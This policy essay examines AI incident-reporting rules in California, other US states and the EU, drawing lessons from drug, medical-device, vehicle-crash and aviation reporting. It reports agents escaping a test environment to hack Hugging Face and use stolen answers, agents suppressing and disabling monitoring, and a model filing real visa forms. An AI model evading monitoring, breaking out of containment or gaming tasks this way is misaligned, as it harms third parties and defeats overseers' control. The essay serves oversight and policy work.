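- *Did the models deceive OpenAI?* They got round its restrictions and used stolen answers, which looks like deception. But they may simply have used every available means to complete the task, and at the time it was not public whether they had tried to hide this.
- *Did it happen outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour?* Arguably it did. The models were in a hacking test, but OpenAI had not designed the test to see whether they would attack a real company.
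- *Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?* Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and was a long way from mass death or destruction.

Officials could have read the last condition more broadly. Arnold and Llerena themselves call the breach the first known autonomous cyberattack by systems not yet available to the public. An event like that could reasonably change an expert's estimate of the risk, even if the damage is small. But the developer interprets the condition first, and one that reads it narrowly can conclude that it has nothing to report. Employers in New York City had similar freedom to decide whether they needed a bias audit.

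Later events may fit the clause better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. That is much closer to subverting a developer's monitoring, though the clause's other conditions would still have to be met.

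Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The breach would have fitted that definition more easily, although OpenAI could still have disputed that it increased the risk.

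OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The breach does not clearly match any of the four outcomes in the AI Act, but OpenAI has signed the Code, which covers serious cyberattacks. OpenAI therefore notified EU officials, although California's law did not require it to notify officials in its home state.

### Who investigated the breach

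The notice to the EU did not automatically trigger an outside investigation, because EU rules do not require one. GovAI describes the investigations that took place as limited and voluntary. They produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.

American state officials used their general powers instead. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On November 16, Bonta sued under California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

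The complaint shows how much officials had not known. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also describes attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own internal systems. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knows about. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the material OpenAI handed over included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

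OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports, and that it was being singled out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

A duty to report losses of control that cause no injuries would probably have given officials much of this list without a subpoena. But reports as short as those the state laws require would not have explained the incidents. A "short and plain statement" need not include the details Arnold and Llerena want to know, for example how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar events had come before.

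### Near misses

Whether the breach was a near miss depends on the harm in question. It was a harm event for Hugging Face, which had to deal with a real break-in, but a near miss and a valuable warning for a legislator worried about attacks that cause $1 billion in damage.

Near misses are useful mainly because they are so common. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, about 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. A hospital that studied only major harm would therefore learn from less than 1% of its reported incidents. By another estimate, near misses can be 300 times as common as harm events.

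It is uncertain whether AI incidents follow the same pattern. We also learn most from near misses when they have the same causes as disasters. A nurse who almost gives a patient the wrong drug has made the same mistake as one who does. It is less obvious that an agent that leaves a test environment to look up answers has much in common with one that would attack a power grid. Still, the same gaps in containment and monitoring could let either agent out.

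So far, developers have mostly chosen for themselves which near misses to disclose. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself. Nobody was hurt and nothing suggests the model deceived Anthropic, so SB 53 probably did not require a report.

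The White House's AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for this. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents. The designers of the federal process will have to decide what counts as an incident, which the states have already found difficult. At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

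Developers have also agreed to share some warnings with each other. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes this agreement, which includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and covers exploitable flaws, threats of unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. None of these categories requires harm to have happened, which suggests that the companies find such early information useful. It is unclear how much they share.

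Other near misses happen outside frontier developers. In October, an evaluation company called Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task, and the agents tried to find the answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. Both organisations published accounts, although no regulator required them to, as Neely (2026) notes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. Even if someone had been hurt, the state laws would not have required Trajectory Labs to report it, because the company does not train frontier models.

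Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think this restriction is a mistake. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to another. If a criminal did the same with a small open model, frontier developers would have nothing to report. But someone who downloads a model and runs it privately has no supervisor, and a criminal will not file a report, so for these models officials would have to rely mainly on reports from victims and security researchers.

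### Narrow and broad thresholds

Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the present state laws is that they provide little new information. If an AI model killed 50 people, the government would hear about it without a reporting law. Officials most need reports of events that outsiders would otherwise miss, often ones in which nobody has yet been hurt. GovAI likewise recommends that reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI has also asked California to extend its law to models still in development (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

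The deception clause also makes a report depend on facts that the report is supposed to help establish. A developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether an event demonstrates greater risk, until it has investigated.

Vague conditions also make evasion easier. Wei and Heim give the example of American rules that did not clearly specify which documents about safety defects car manufacturers had to hand over. Some manufacturers denied that the defects existed or were related to safety, and one later recalled its cars because of the problem it had denied.

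A broad definition has drawbacks too, because the office that receives the reports may be unable to find the important ones. If a developer's agents ran a million sessions a day and severely evaded monitoring as often as those in Zhang's study, a duty to report every case would produce about 20,000 reports a day. Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make, but no method of triage would work with that many reports.

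A broad duty can also make reports worse. If a company risks a fine for leaving out an event but faces no penalty for an unnecessary report, its lawyers will tell it to report everything, in language that admits as little as possible. Engineers may have to write these reports when they should be dealing with the incident. Companies might also look less carefully for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do risk assessments badly or not at all if their duty to report depends on the assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it. They have the same reason to neglect monitoring if the law sets no minimum standard for that.

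However, these burdens depend on which events a law adds. More than 80 losses of control is an alarming number for one company, but a small number of reports for a government office to read. If six developers each had as many, the office would receive about 500 reports. A few specialists could handle that, provided the definition left out the small deceptions that occur in ordinary coding sessions.

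Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce the burden of reporting. The law could require only a short report for many kinds of event and reserve long reports and investigations for the worst. Except in emergencies, a company could send a brief notice first and the details once it has dealt with the problem. It could report less urgent events at regular intervals, anonymising and combining some of them. They would also give an agency limited power to adjust the definition, since an event that is surprising this year may be routine next year.

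### Three events to test the definitions

Three invented events at Larkfield show where each threshold works and where it fails.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes part of a test environment, but a second barrier stops it | Only if the deception clause applies | Probably not reportable |
| A user seriously harms himself after months of talking to a chatbot | Probably not reportable | Reportable within 15 days if the chatbot contributed |
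| Someone steals a copy of the model's weights, but nobody has used it | Not reportable | Reportable within 5 days |

In the escape, Larkfield's agent gets through the first barrier of its test environment, an alarm goes off, and engineers end the test before the agent reaches anyone else's systems. Larkfield can argue that the agent found a gap and did not deceive anyone. If the test was meant to see whether agents would use deception to escape, the deception clause excludes the event. But officials would want to know if the same thing had happened at three developers in a month.

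A rule that covered every attempt to cross a barrier would be too broad, because agents under test may try thousands of times, and testers often want them to. A better rule would require a report when an agent gets past a barrier that the developer relied on to contain it. Engineers can establish that from their records without deciding what the agent intended. If a second barrier then stopped the agent, a quarterly summary would probably be enough. If the agent reached the internet, as OpenAI's did, officials would need to know within days so that they could warn possible victims.

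In the second event, a 19-year-old talks to Larkfield's chatbot for hours a day over four months and then seriously injures himself. His mother finds conversations in which the chatbot agreed with his reasons for doing it. In the three states, Larkfield could plausibly say it had not lost control of the model, since the chatbot was only answering a user. In Europe, the incident counts if the chatbot's answers led to the injury, even indirectly. But the young man may also have been ill, lonely or in debt, and Larkfield can't tell from the conversations alone how much each of these mattered.

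Lowering the threshold for near misses would help less here. Many people discuss self-harm with chatbots and come to no harm, and a duty to report every such conversation would send the government private details about people who had only asked for help. Larkfield may not know when a user has been injured. The user's family or doctor will know first, so they need an easy way to report it. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. A law could therefore require Larkfield to accept reports from the public and pass on the serious ones. Officials could then look for patterns across many cases, which might show a causal link that no single case could.

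Model theft makes the best case for a lower threshold. Suppose someone copies the weights of Larkfield's strongest model from a contractor's computer, and six weeks later there is no sign that anyone has used them. Larkfield can't undo the theft, because it can't switch off a copy on someone else's machines. Such thefts are easy to define and rare enough that reports of them would not overwhelm any office. California and Illinois already exempt incident reports from public records requests, which should ease any worry that news of the theft would embarrass Larkfield or attract other thieves. Arnold and Llerena want model theft to be reportable even when it has caused no harm, and it is hard to find a good argument against this. Under the present state laws, Larkfield would not have to report the theft until someone had died or been injured, when it would be too late for the police to prevent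 the harm.

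## How much reporting systems miss

A broader definition would oblige Larkfield to report the theft of its weights, but only if Larkfield noticed the theft. However lawmakers define an incident, the number of reports also depends on how many events happen and on three chances:

reports = events × chance that someone notices × chance that they trace the event to the AI system × chance that they report it

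Each chance applies only to the events that got through the step before. Suppose Larkfield's models cause 1,000 reportable events in a year. People notice half of them, trace half of those to a model, and report a fifth of the ones they have traced:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 50

The office that receives the reports learns of 5% of the events. A legal duty to report mainly raises the last probability, that someone who could report an event does so. Even with full compliance, the office would get only 250 reports and miss three quarters of the events.

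### What a rising count means

Suppose the office gets 100 reports the following year. Several different changes could produce that number:

| | Uses of the models | Events | Share that people report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| The models do more harm | 10 million | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| People use them more | 20 million | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| People report more | 10 million | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
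| The models do less harm, but people report much more | 10 million | 800 | 12.5% | 100 |

In the last row, harm has fallen by a fifth while the number of reports has doubled. An official who sees only the number of reports can't tell these cases apart. Developers know how much people use their models, so a law could require them to supply that figure with their reports. The share of events that people report is harder to find out, because someone has to count the events independently, for example by reading a random sample of sessions.

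### Looking for signals without knowing total use

Drug regulators have the same difficulty. They receive reports of suspected side effects, but the reports don't show how many people took each drug without any trouble. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed a way to search British reports for warning signs despite this. They compared the share of a drug's reports that concerned a particular reaction with the same share for drugs in general.

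The method would work in the same way for AI models. Suppose an office has these reports and is worried about chatbots that encourage delusions:

| | Reports of delusions | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's model | 30 | 600 | 5% |
| All other models | 40 | 4,000 | 1% |

The proportional reporting ratio is (30/600) / (40/4,000) = 5. Total use has little effect on this ratio. If Larkfield's model had twice as many users, the office would expect about 60 reports of delusions out of 1,200, which is still 5%.

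Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if it had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the figures depart from what chance would produce, and for Larkfield's model it is about 56. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 3 to 8, so chance is a poor explanation.

A test of the method on 15 newly marketed drugs produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, which suggests that the method finds real ones. Another 13% probably came from the patient's disease, and 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The EU's medicines regulator, EMA, later built the ratio into its system for analysing reports.

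A ratio of 5 does not mean that Larkfield's model is five times as likely to encourage delusions. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) explains that such ratios can't measure risk, because nobody knows how many people were exposed or what share of them reported. If Larkfield had 60 million users and the other developers had 20 million in total, there would be 0.5 reports of delusions per million users at Larkfield and 2 per million elsewhere. Larkfield's ratio would be high only because, compared with users elsewhere, its users reported other problems even less often.

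The ratio doesn't prove causation either. People already prone to delusions might prefer Larkfield's chatbot because it is friendlier, or a newspaper story about one case might have prompted other families to report theirs.

A low ratio does not prove that a product is safe. If Larkfield's customers sent in 2,400 complaints about slow answers, its share would fall to 30 out of 3,000, or 1%. The ratio would drop to 1 and the signal would disappear, even though users would be no safer. The ratios would also be close to 1 if every chatbot encouraged delusions equally. This is a bigger problem for AI than for medicine, because a drug database covers many different products, while the few leading chatbots are built in similar ways.

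Fusaroli and colleagues cite an estimate that over 66% of published analyses of this kind over-interpreted their findings, for instance by claiming that a drug had caused the reaction. An office that finds a signal should therefore read the individual reports and, if they look worrying, commission a study that counts users as well as cases.

### The record in medicine

The 5% in the Larkfield example is close to the reporting rate for drug side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in each study had searched intensively for side effects, so they could work out how many had never reached the official reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%.

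In the middle half of the estimates, 82% to 98% of side effects went unreported. At 82%, each report represents about six side effects, and at 98% it represents 50. So a regulator can't multiply the number of reports by a standard factor to get the number of events.

The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report serious cases more reliably. In general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals it was 95% even for the more serious ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. Hospital staff could hardly have overlooked such a reaction, so most of the loss probably came at the later steps. Much better reporting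 is possible, since an Australian centre mentioned in the same review had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

These figures are an uncertain guide to AI because they come from systems that rely heavily on busy doctors to take the initiative. Frontier developers have a legal duty to report and face fines if they don't, but they have to report problems with their own products, whereas doctors usually report side effects of somebody else's.

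### Reports about AI medical devices

Makers of medical devices in the United States have to report on their own products too, telling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's database and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

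Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor sold directly to consumers, accounted for 594 of these reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, since their makers may just be more diligent about reporting. Many of the reports on the glucose monitor described mistakes by users, such as using an expired test strip. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

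Many reports lacked basic facts. None of the 943 included the location of the event, 298 had no date, and 610 had no information on whether the person reporting was a health professional. Location matters especially for AI, because a system that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients. The gaps are not always the manufacturer's fault, since the maker of the glucose monitor sometimes asked users for details and got no reply.

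The categories were also unreliable. The database listed two deaths, but both reports indicated that the device was not involved. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly gave a patient a clean result. The company filed this as an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

Some failures can't appear in reports of individual events. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single patient can tell that anything is wrong, because someone with an 80% chance of a disease may still be healthy. Only someone who compares all 100 predictions with the diagnoses can see the error. Similarly, if a chatbot gave slightly worse medical advice in Spanish than in English, each Spanish speaker would see only their own answers and have nothing to compare them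 with.

Reports also gave no warning about many devices that manufacturers later recalled. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. For 22 of the 43, they found neither a report in the FDA's database nor a safety notice from any of 18 European countries. They matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some. Still, half of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources had been recalled, compared with 2.7% of the devices that appeared in neither.

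### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The closest precedent for AI incident reporting is an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, first issued in 2021. The order names dozens of companies and requires them to report certain crashes. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, at least under some conditions, and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human pays attention. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these thresholds:

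| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | Within 5 days | Not reportable |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | Monthly | Not reportable |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000 | Monthly, if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | Not reportable |

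Two features of the order would be worth copying for AI. A company must report a crash if the system was switched on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so nobody has to decide first whether the software was to blame. The deadline starts as soon as the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts. Under the deception clause in the state AI laws, by contrast, the duty to report depends on what a model did and how much risk this demonstrated.

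The 2025 amendment made the order less demanding. It added the $1,000 threshold and removed a one-day deadline (Mayer Brown, 2025). Companies no longer have to file in months when they have nothing to report. Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the amendment did not meaningfully address under-reporting by companies.

In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in this form and said it planned to make it a permanent rule. It rejected a suggestion that companies report near misses, because this would increase their burden. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates the present burden at 19,208 hours a year across the industry, or about ten full-time jobs. That is very little for a system that, according to NHTSA, has informed numerous investigations. Reporting near misses could take far more time, though, because cars brake sharply much more often than they crash.

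The crash data can't show which company's vehicles are safest. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. A company could therefore report few crashes because its cars are safe or because it rarely hears about crashes.

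A company can also file a report that leaves out the most important fact. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits that same month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report. California's utilities regulator fined it a further $112,500. The penalties total about $2.1 million, but losing the permits probably hurt Cruise more.

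Under the formula at the start of this section, the crash counts as a reporting success because Cruise noticed it, traced it to its own vehicle and reported it. Officials could establish what really happened because there was a video. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the developer's log, so a reporting law needs to give officials access to the logs behind a report.

### Who would notice an event involving general-purpose AI

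A robotaxi company has cameras on its vehicles and usually learns of a crash immediately. But people who see harm from general-purpose AI often don't know which model was involved.

| Source | What it notices | Can it trace the event to a model? | Does it report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Strange behaviour in their own logs | Usually | They must report some events, but reports can hurt them |
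| Users | Harm that they recognise as harm | They know the product, but not always the model behind it | Few know where to send a report |
| Downstream firms | Effects on their customers and systems | They know the model, but their own software may be at fault | The state laws don't require it |
| News-based databases | Events that reach a journalist | Only if someone involved discloses it | Volunteers submit cases |

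Developers have the most information about how their systems perform after release, as Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) points out. But their logs contain conversations and rarely what happened afterwards. If someone follows bad medical advice and ends up in hospital, the developer may see only that the conversation ended. Developers also agree to keep no logs for some business customers. And a developer can overlook what its own agents are doing, as OpenAI did during the attack on Hugging Face.

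Users can fill some of these gaps if they have somewhere to report. Wei and Heim found that not all developers offered a way to report harm, and that the existing forms did not always record what harm had occurred. Dai, Raji and colleagues proposed a more ambitious scheme in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025). Anyone who interacts with an AI system could report an experience that seemed wrong to them, and the scheme's operators would combine the reports over time to evaluate the system. A single complaint about a Spanish answer would not show a pattern, but several hundred similar ones could prompt someone to test the model in both languages.

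Even a good scheme of this kind would miss anyone who never learns that an answer was false. A person whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged may think the conversations went well. Many victims, such as a job applicant whom an AI system rejected or a woman whose face appears in a fake video, are not users. Organised groups could also flood the scheme with complaints about a model they dislike, so its operators would have to check for this before treating a cluster of reports as evidence of a problem.

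Downstream firms, which build products on a developer's model, often see consequences that the developer can't, such as which of a bank's customers lost money or which of a hospital's patients got worse. But a firm that reports a failure may be admitting its own mistake, since the cause could be its instructions to the model or the data it supplied. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend mandatory reporting for core developers and voluntary reporting for downstream firms and users. They acknowledge that voluntary reporting tends to be incomplete even when the law protects those who report. An office could therefore expect few reports from banks and hospitals unless it gave them a reason to take part.

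Collecting information from several groups at once may help. Wei and Heim describe how this works for pesticides, which can harm the farm workers who spray them and people who eat the crops much later. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies all contribute information. An AI office could similarly ask hospitals about self-harm and banks about fraud. It could then use the overlap between their cases and the developers' reports to estimate the minimum number of events that both had missed, just as the overlap between two testing teams' findings gives a minimum estimate of the flaws that both teams missed.

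Until official systems mature, researchers rely heavily on public collections such as the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit cases, many of them from the news. No company can veto an entry. These collections have documented real harm, but Wei and Heim find that they often lack the information others would need to learn from an event. A news article about a chatbot's bad advice seldom includes the model version, the instructions it was running under or the full conversation. The number of entries also depends on what journalists find interesting, so a rise is weak evidence that AI is doing more harm. Journalists are more likely to cover a lawyer who cites invented cases in court than a thousand small billing errors.

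All of these sources work poorly for models that anyone can download and run. Officials would have to rely mainly on victims, who may notice an attack but have no way to tell which model carried it out, or whether a model was involved. Agents on the internet pose the same problem when nothing connects them to the person or company that runs them. A law could require agents to carry an identifier, but people willing to break the law would leave it off.

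In such cases tracing is the weakest step by far. If there were 1,000 attacks and people noticed half of them but could trace only 1% of those to a model, the office would get at most five reports, however strict the duty to report. It would learn more if it also accepted reports from victims who only suspected that AI was involved. If a fifth of the victims who noticed an attack came forward, it would have 100 reports. It would also receive reports of attacks made without AI, and its staff would need to be able to tell the difference.

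## From findings to investigations and new rules

When a report arrives, officials have to decide how urgent it is, secure the evidence, find the cause, get the fault fixed and warn others who may have the same fault. A duty to report doesn't provide the staff or legal powers for any of this. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an association of leading developers, cautions that a reporting mandate "does not automatically generate the capacity to respond".

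### Who can act on a report

| Step | California and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sort reports by urgency | State officials must review developers' reports | The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives them |
| Preserve logs | Only the general duty to keep evidence once a lawsuit is likely | Signatories of the Code of Practice keep incident records for at least five years |
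| Investigate causes | The attorney general, with general powers such as subpoenas | The Commission can demand information and evaluate the model |
| Require a fix | A court, if the attorney general sues | The Commission can require changes or withdrawal of the model |
| Warn other developers | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Revise the rule | The legislature | EU lawmakers, though the Code is easier to update than the Act |

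California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every report from a developer, but doesn't set a deadline or an order of priority. A developer must report an imminent danger within 24 hours, but it can report to another authority, such as a local police force, so the most urgent reports may not reach the office first. A police officer who hears that an AI agent is attacking a hospital's computers may not know whom to call.

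Officials can reasonably sort reports by whether the harm is still spreading and whether the evidence will soon disappear. If someone has stolen a model's weights, officials need to act that day. If an agent filled in real forms by mistake and the developer has stopped it, officials can wait a week, provided the developer keeps the logs.

SB 53 does not require a developer to keep its logs. The law's only retention rule requires developers that publish documents with redactions to keep the full text for five years. Aviation investigators lost evidence in January 2024 after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the emergency. Congress ordered 25-hour recorders for airliners later that year. An AI developer's logs can also be deleted routinely, by engineers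 who may not know that anything happened.

Finding the cause is harder still under state law. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services question staff, inspect a test environment or order a developer to change anything. California's attorney general has to use powers that exist for other purposes, as he did when he subpoenaed OpenAI and later sued it over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. A court could order OpenAI to change its practices, but lawsuits take years, and its models will have changed many times by then.

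SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause mentions only large developers, which can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would therefore face no fine under that clause for failing to report.

### The European Union's powers

The EU has given its officials much broader powers to obtain information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer of a general-purpose model to provide documents and information. The Commission must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. A developer that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

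If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a developer to comply with its obligations or, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. A recall has little effect on weights that people have already downloaded, but it amounts to a shutdown order for a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

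These powers are better suited to finding out what a model can do than to reconstructing an incident. To understand the attack on Hugging Face, an investigator would need to know which alarms went off, who saw them and why nobody stopped the agents. Documents may contain some of this, if the developer kept them. Otherwise the investigator would have to talk to the engineers, and the AI Act gives the Commission no specific power to interview a model developer's staff. The AI Office's small safety team also can't investigate many incidents at once.

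### What California can learn from its own reports

SB 53's means of turning reports into better rules are modest. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass the confidential incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" trade secrets and security. The recipients don't include other developers, or companies that the same kind of agent might attack next.

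Starting in January 2027, the Office must write a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymised and aggregated information. There are so few developers that if the report describes an incident in enough detail to be instructive, most readers in the industry will guess whose it was. But lawmakers will learn almost nothing from a bare total, such as two incidents involving deception. Totals are also of little help with any of the uses Wei and Heim list for incident data, which include discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance.

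The yearly report also covers only critical safety incidents. Officials decided that the Hugging Face breach wasn't one, so the Office doesn't have to include it, even though it did more than any other event to change Californian politicians' minds about AI.

The law's other source of revision, the Department of Technology's yearly review, has the same gap. It covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not of a critical safety incident, the definition that failed in July. The Legislature can still change that definition, but nobody is responsible for recommending that it do so.

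The same law has a broader definition in its chapter on whistleblowers, which counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it damages property, whereas the chapter on reporting requires a death or an injury. The broader definition helps determine which employees the law protects. A developer's employee could therefore be protected because her job is to prevent such thefts, even though her employer would have no duty to report one that only damaged property.

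California could even lose the reports it gets now. The Office may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, even if that rule doesn't require developers to send reports to California. Reporting to one national recipient would be simpler for developers. But the White House is still designing its reporting process, and a state that relied on it would need guaranteed access to the results.

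Ziosi and colleagues, in their November guide to implementing the law, argue that California's choices now about coverage, frameworks and how to sort incident reports will shape how it manages AI risks for years. They also write that the state must ensure it gets enough information on serious incidents and strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Recruiting staff will be part of the problem. One member of the guide's writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another has gone to Anthropic and one of the guide's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

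### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published a brief by Zaheed Kara on how to repair both the state and the European systems. It observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies, the companies their agents had breached and government evaluators. The mandatory reporting systems had contributed nothing to this. Its recommendations address most of the gaps described above:

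| Recommendation | The gap |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | The state laws cover only one narrow kind |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The July breach began in a test, and it is unclear when a model in training counts |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Investigations so far have been voluntary and limited |
| Make it easier to trace agents | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it |
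| Specify which data developers must preserve | Developers mostly decide which logs to keep |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Companies fear that others will use a report against them |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | No official routinely follows up |

Lawmakers could adopt the first two by changing a definition. The rule on preserving data also imposes a fairly light burden, at least for a developer's own agents. Records of everything an agent did in a test, including the tools it used and the alarms it set off, raise few privacy concerns. A law should treat these records separately from customers' conversations, because keeping every conversation for years would raise many such concerns.

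Independent investigation and follow-up require a public body with money and expert staff. Tracing will probably take the longest, because it depends on technology and on the cooperation of people who may have reasons to hide.

The Frontier Model Forum disagrees with the first recommendation. It thinks voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than mandatory reporting does, because broad reporting duties produce too many reports and discourage companies from warning each other. The Forum runs the channel that leading developers already use to share some warnings. Developers may use this information only for safety and security, for example to improve tests or block a known attack.

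The Frontier Model Forum writes that the channel's first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no examples. The channel could be very useful to its members and still leave out everyone else, including officials, smaller developers and companies like Hugging Face. The Forum says it is working to include other developers and exploring how to share information with governments.

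Its worry about discouraging candour is reasonable, though. If telling a competitor about a flaw triggered a duty to tell the attorney general, a company's lawyers might stop it from telling the competitor. A law could avoid this by basing the duty on the event itself, whether or not the company has discussed it with anyone. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, drew on other industries' experience to argue for combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, and near misses seem well suited to this approach. Developers would have to report the few that crossed a clear line, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed environment, and could share the rest among themselves.

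### Two models from aviation

American aviation separates learning from punishment in two ways, with one system for near misses and another for accidents.

The near-miss system was set up because of a crash. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, responded by inviting confidential reports. Pilots did not trust the FAA with them because it could take away their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

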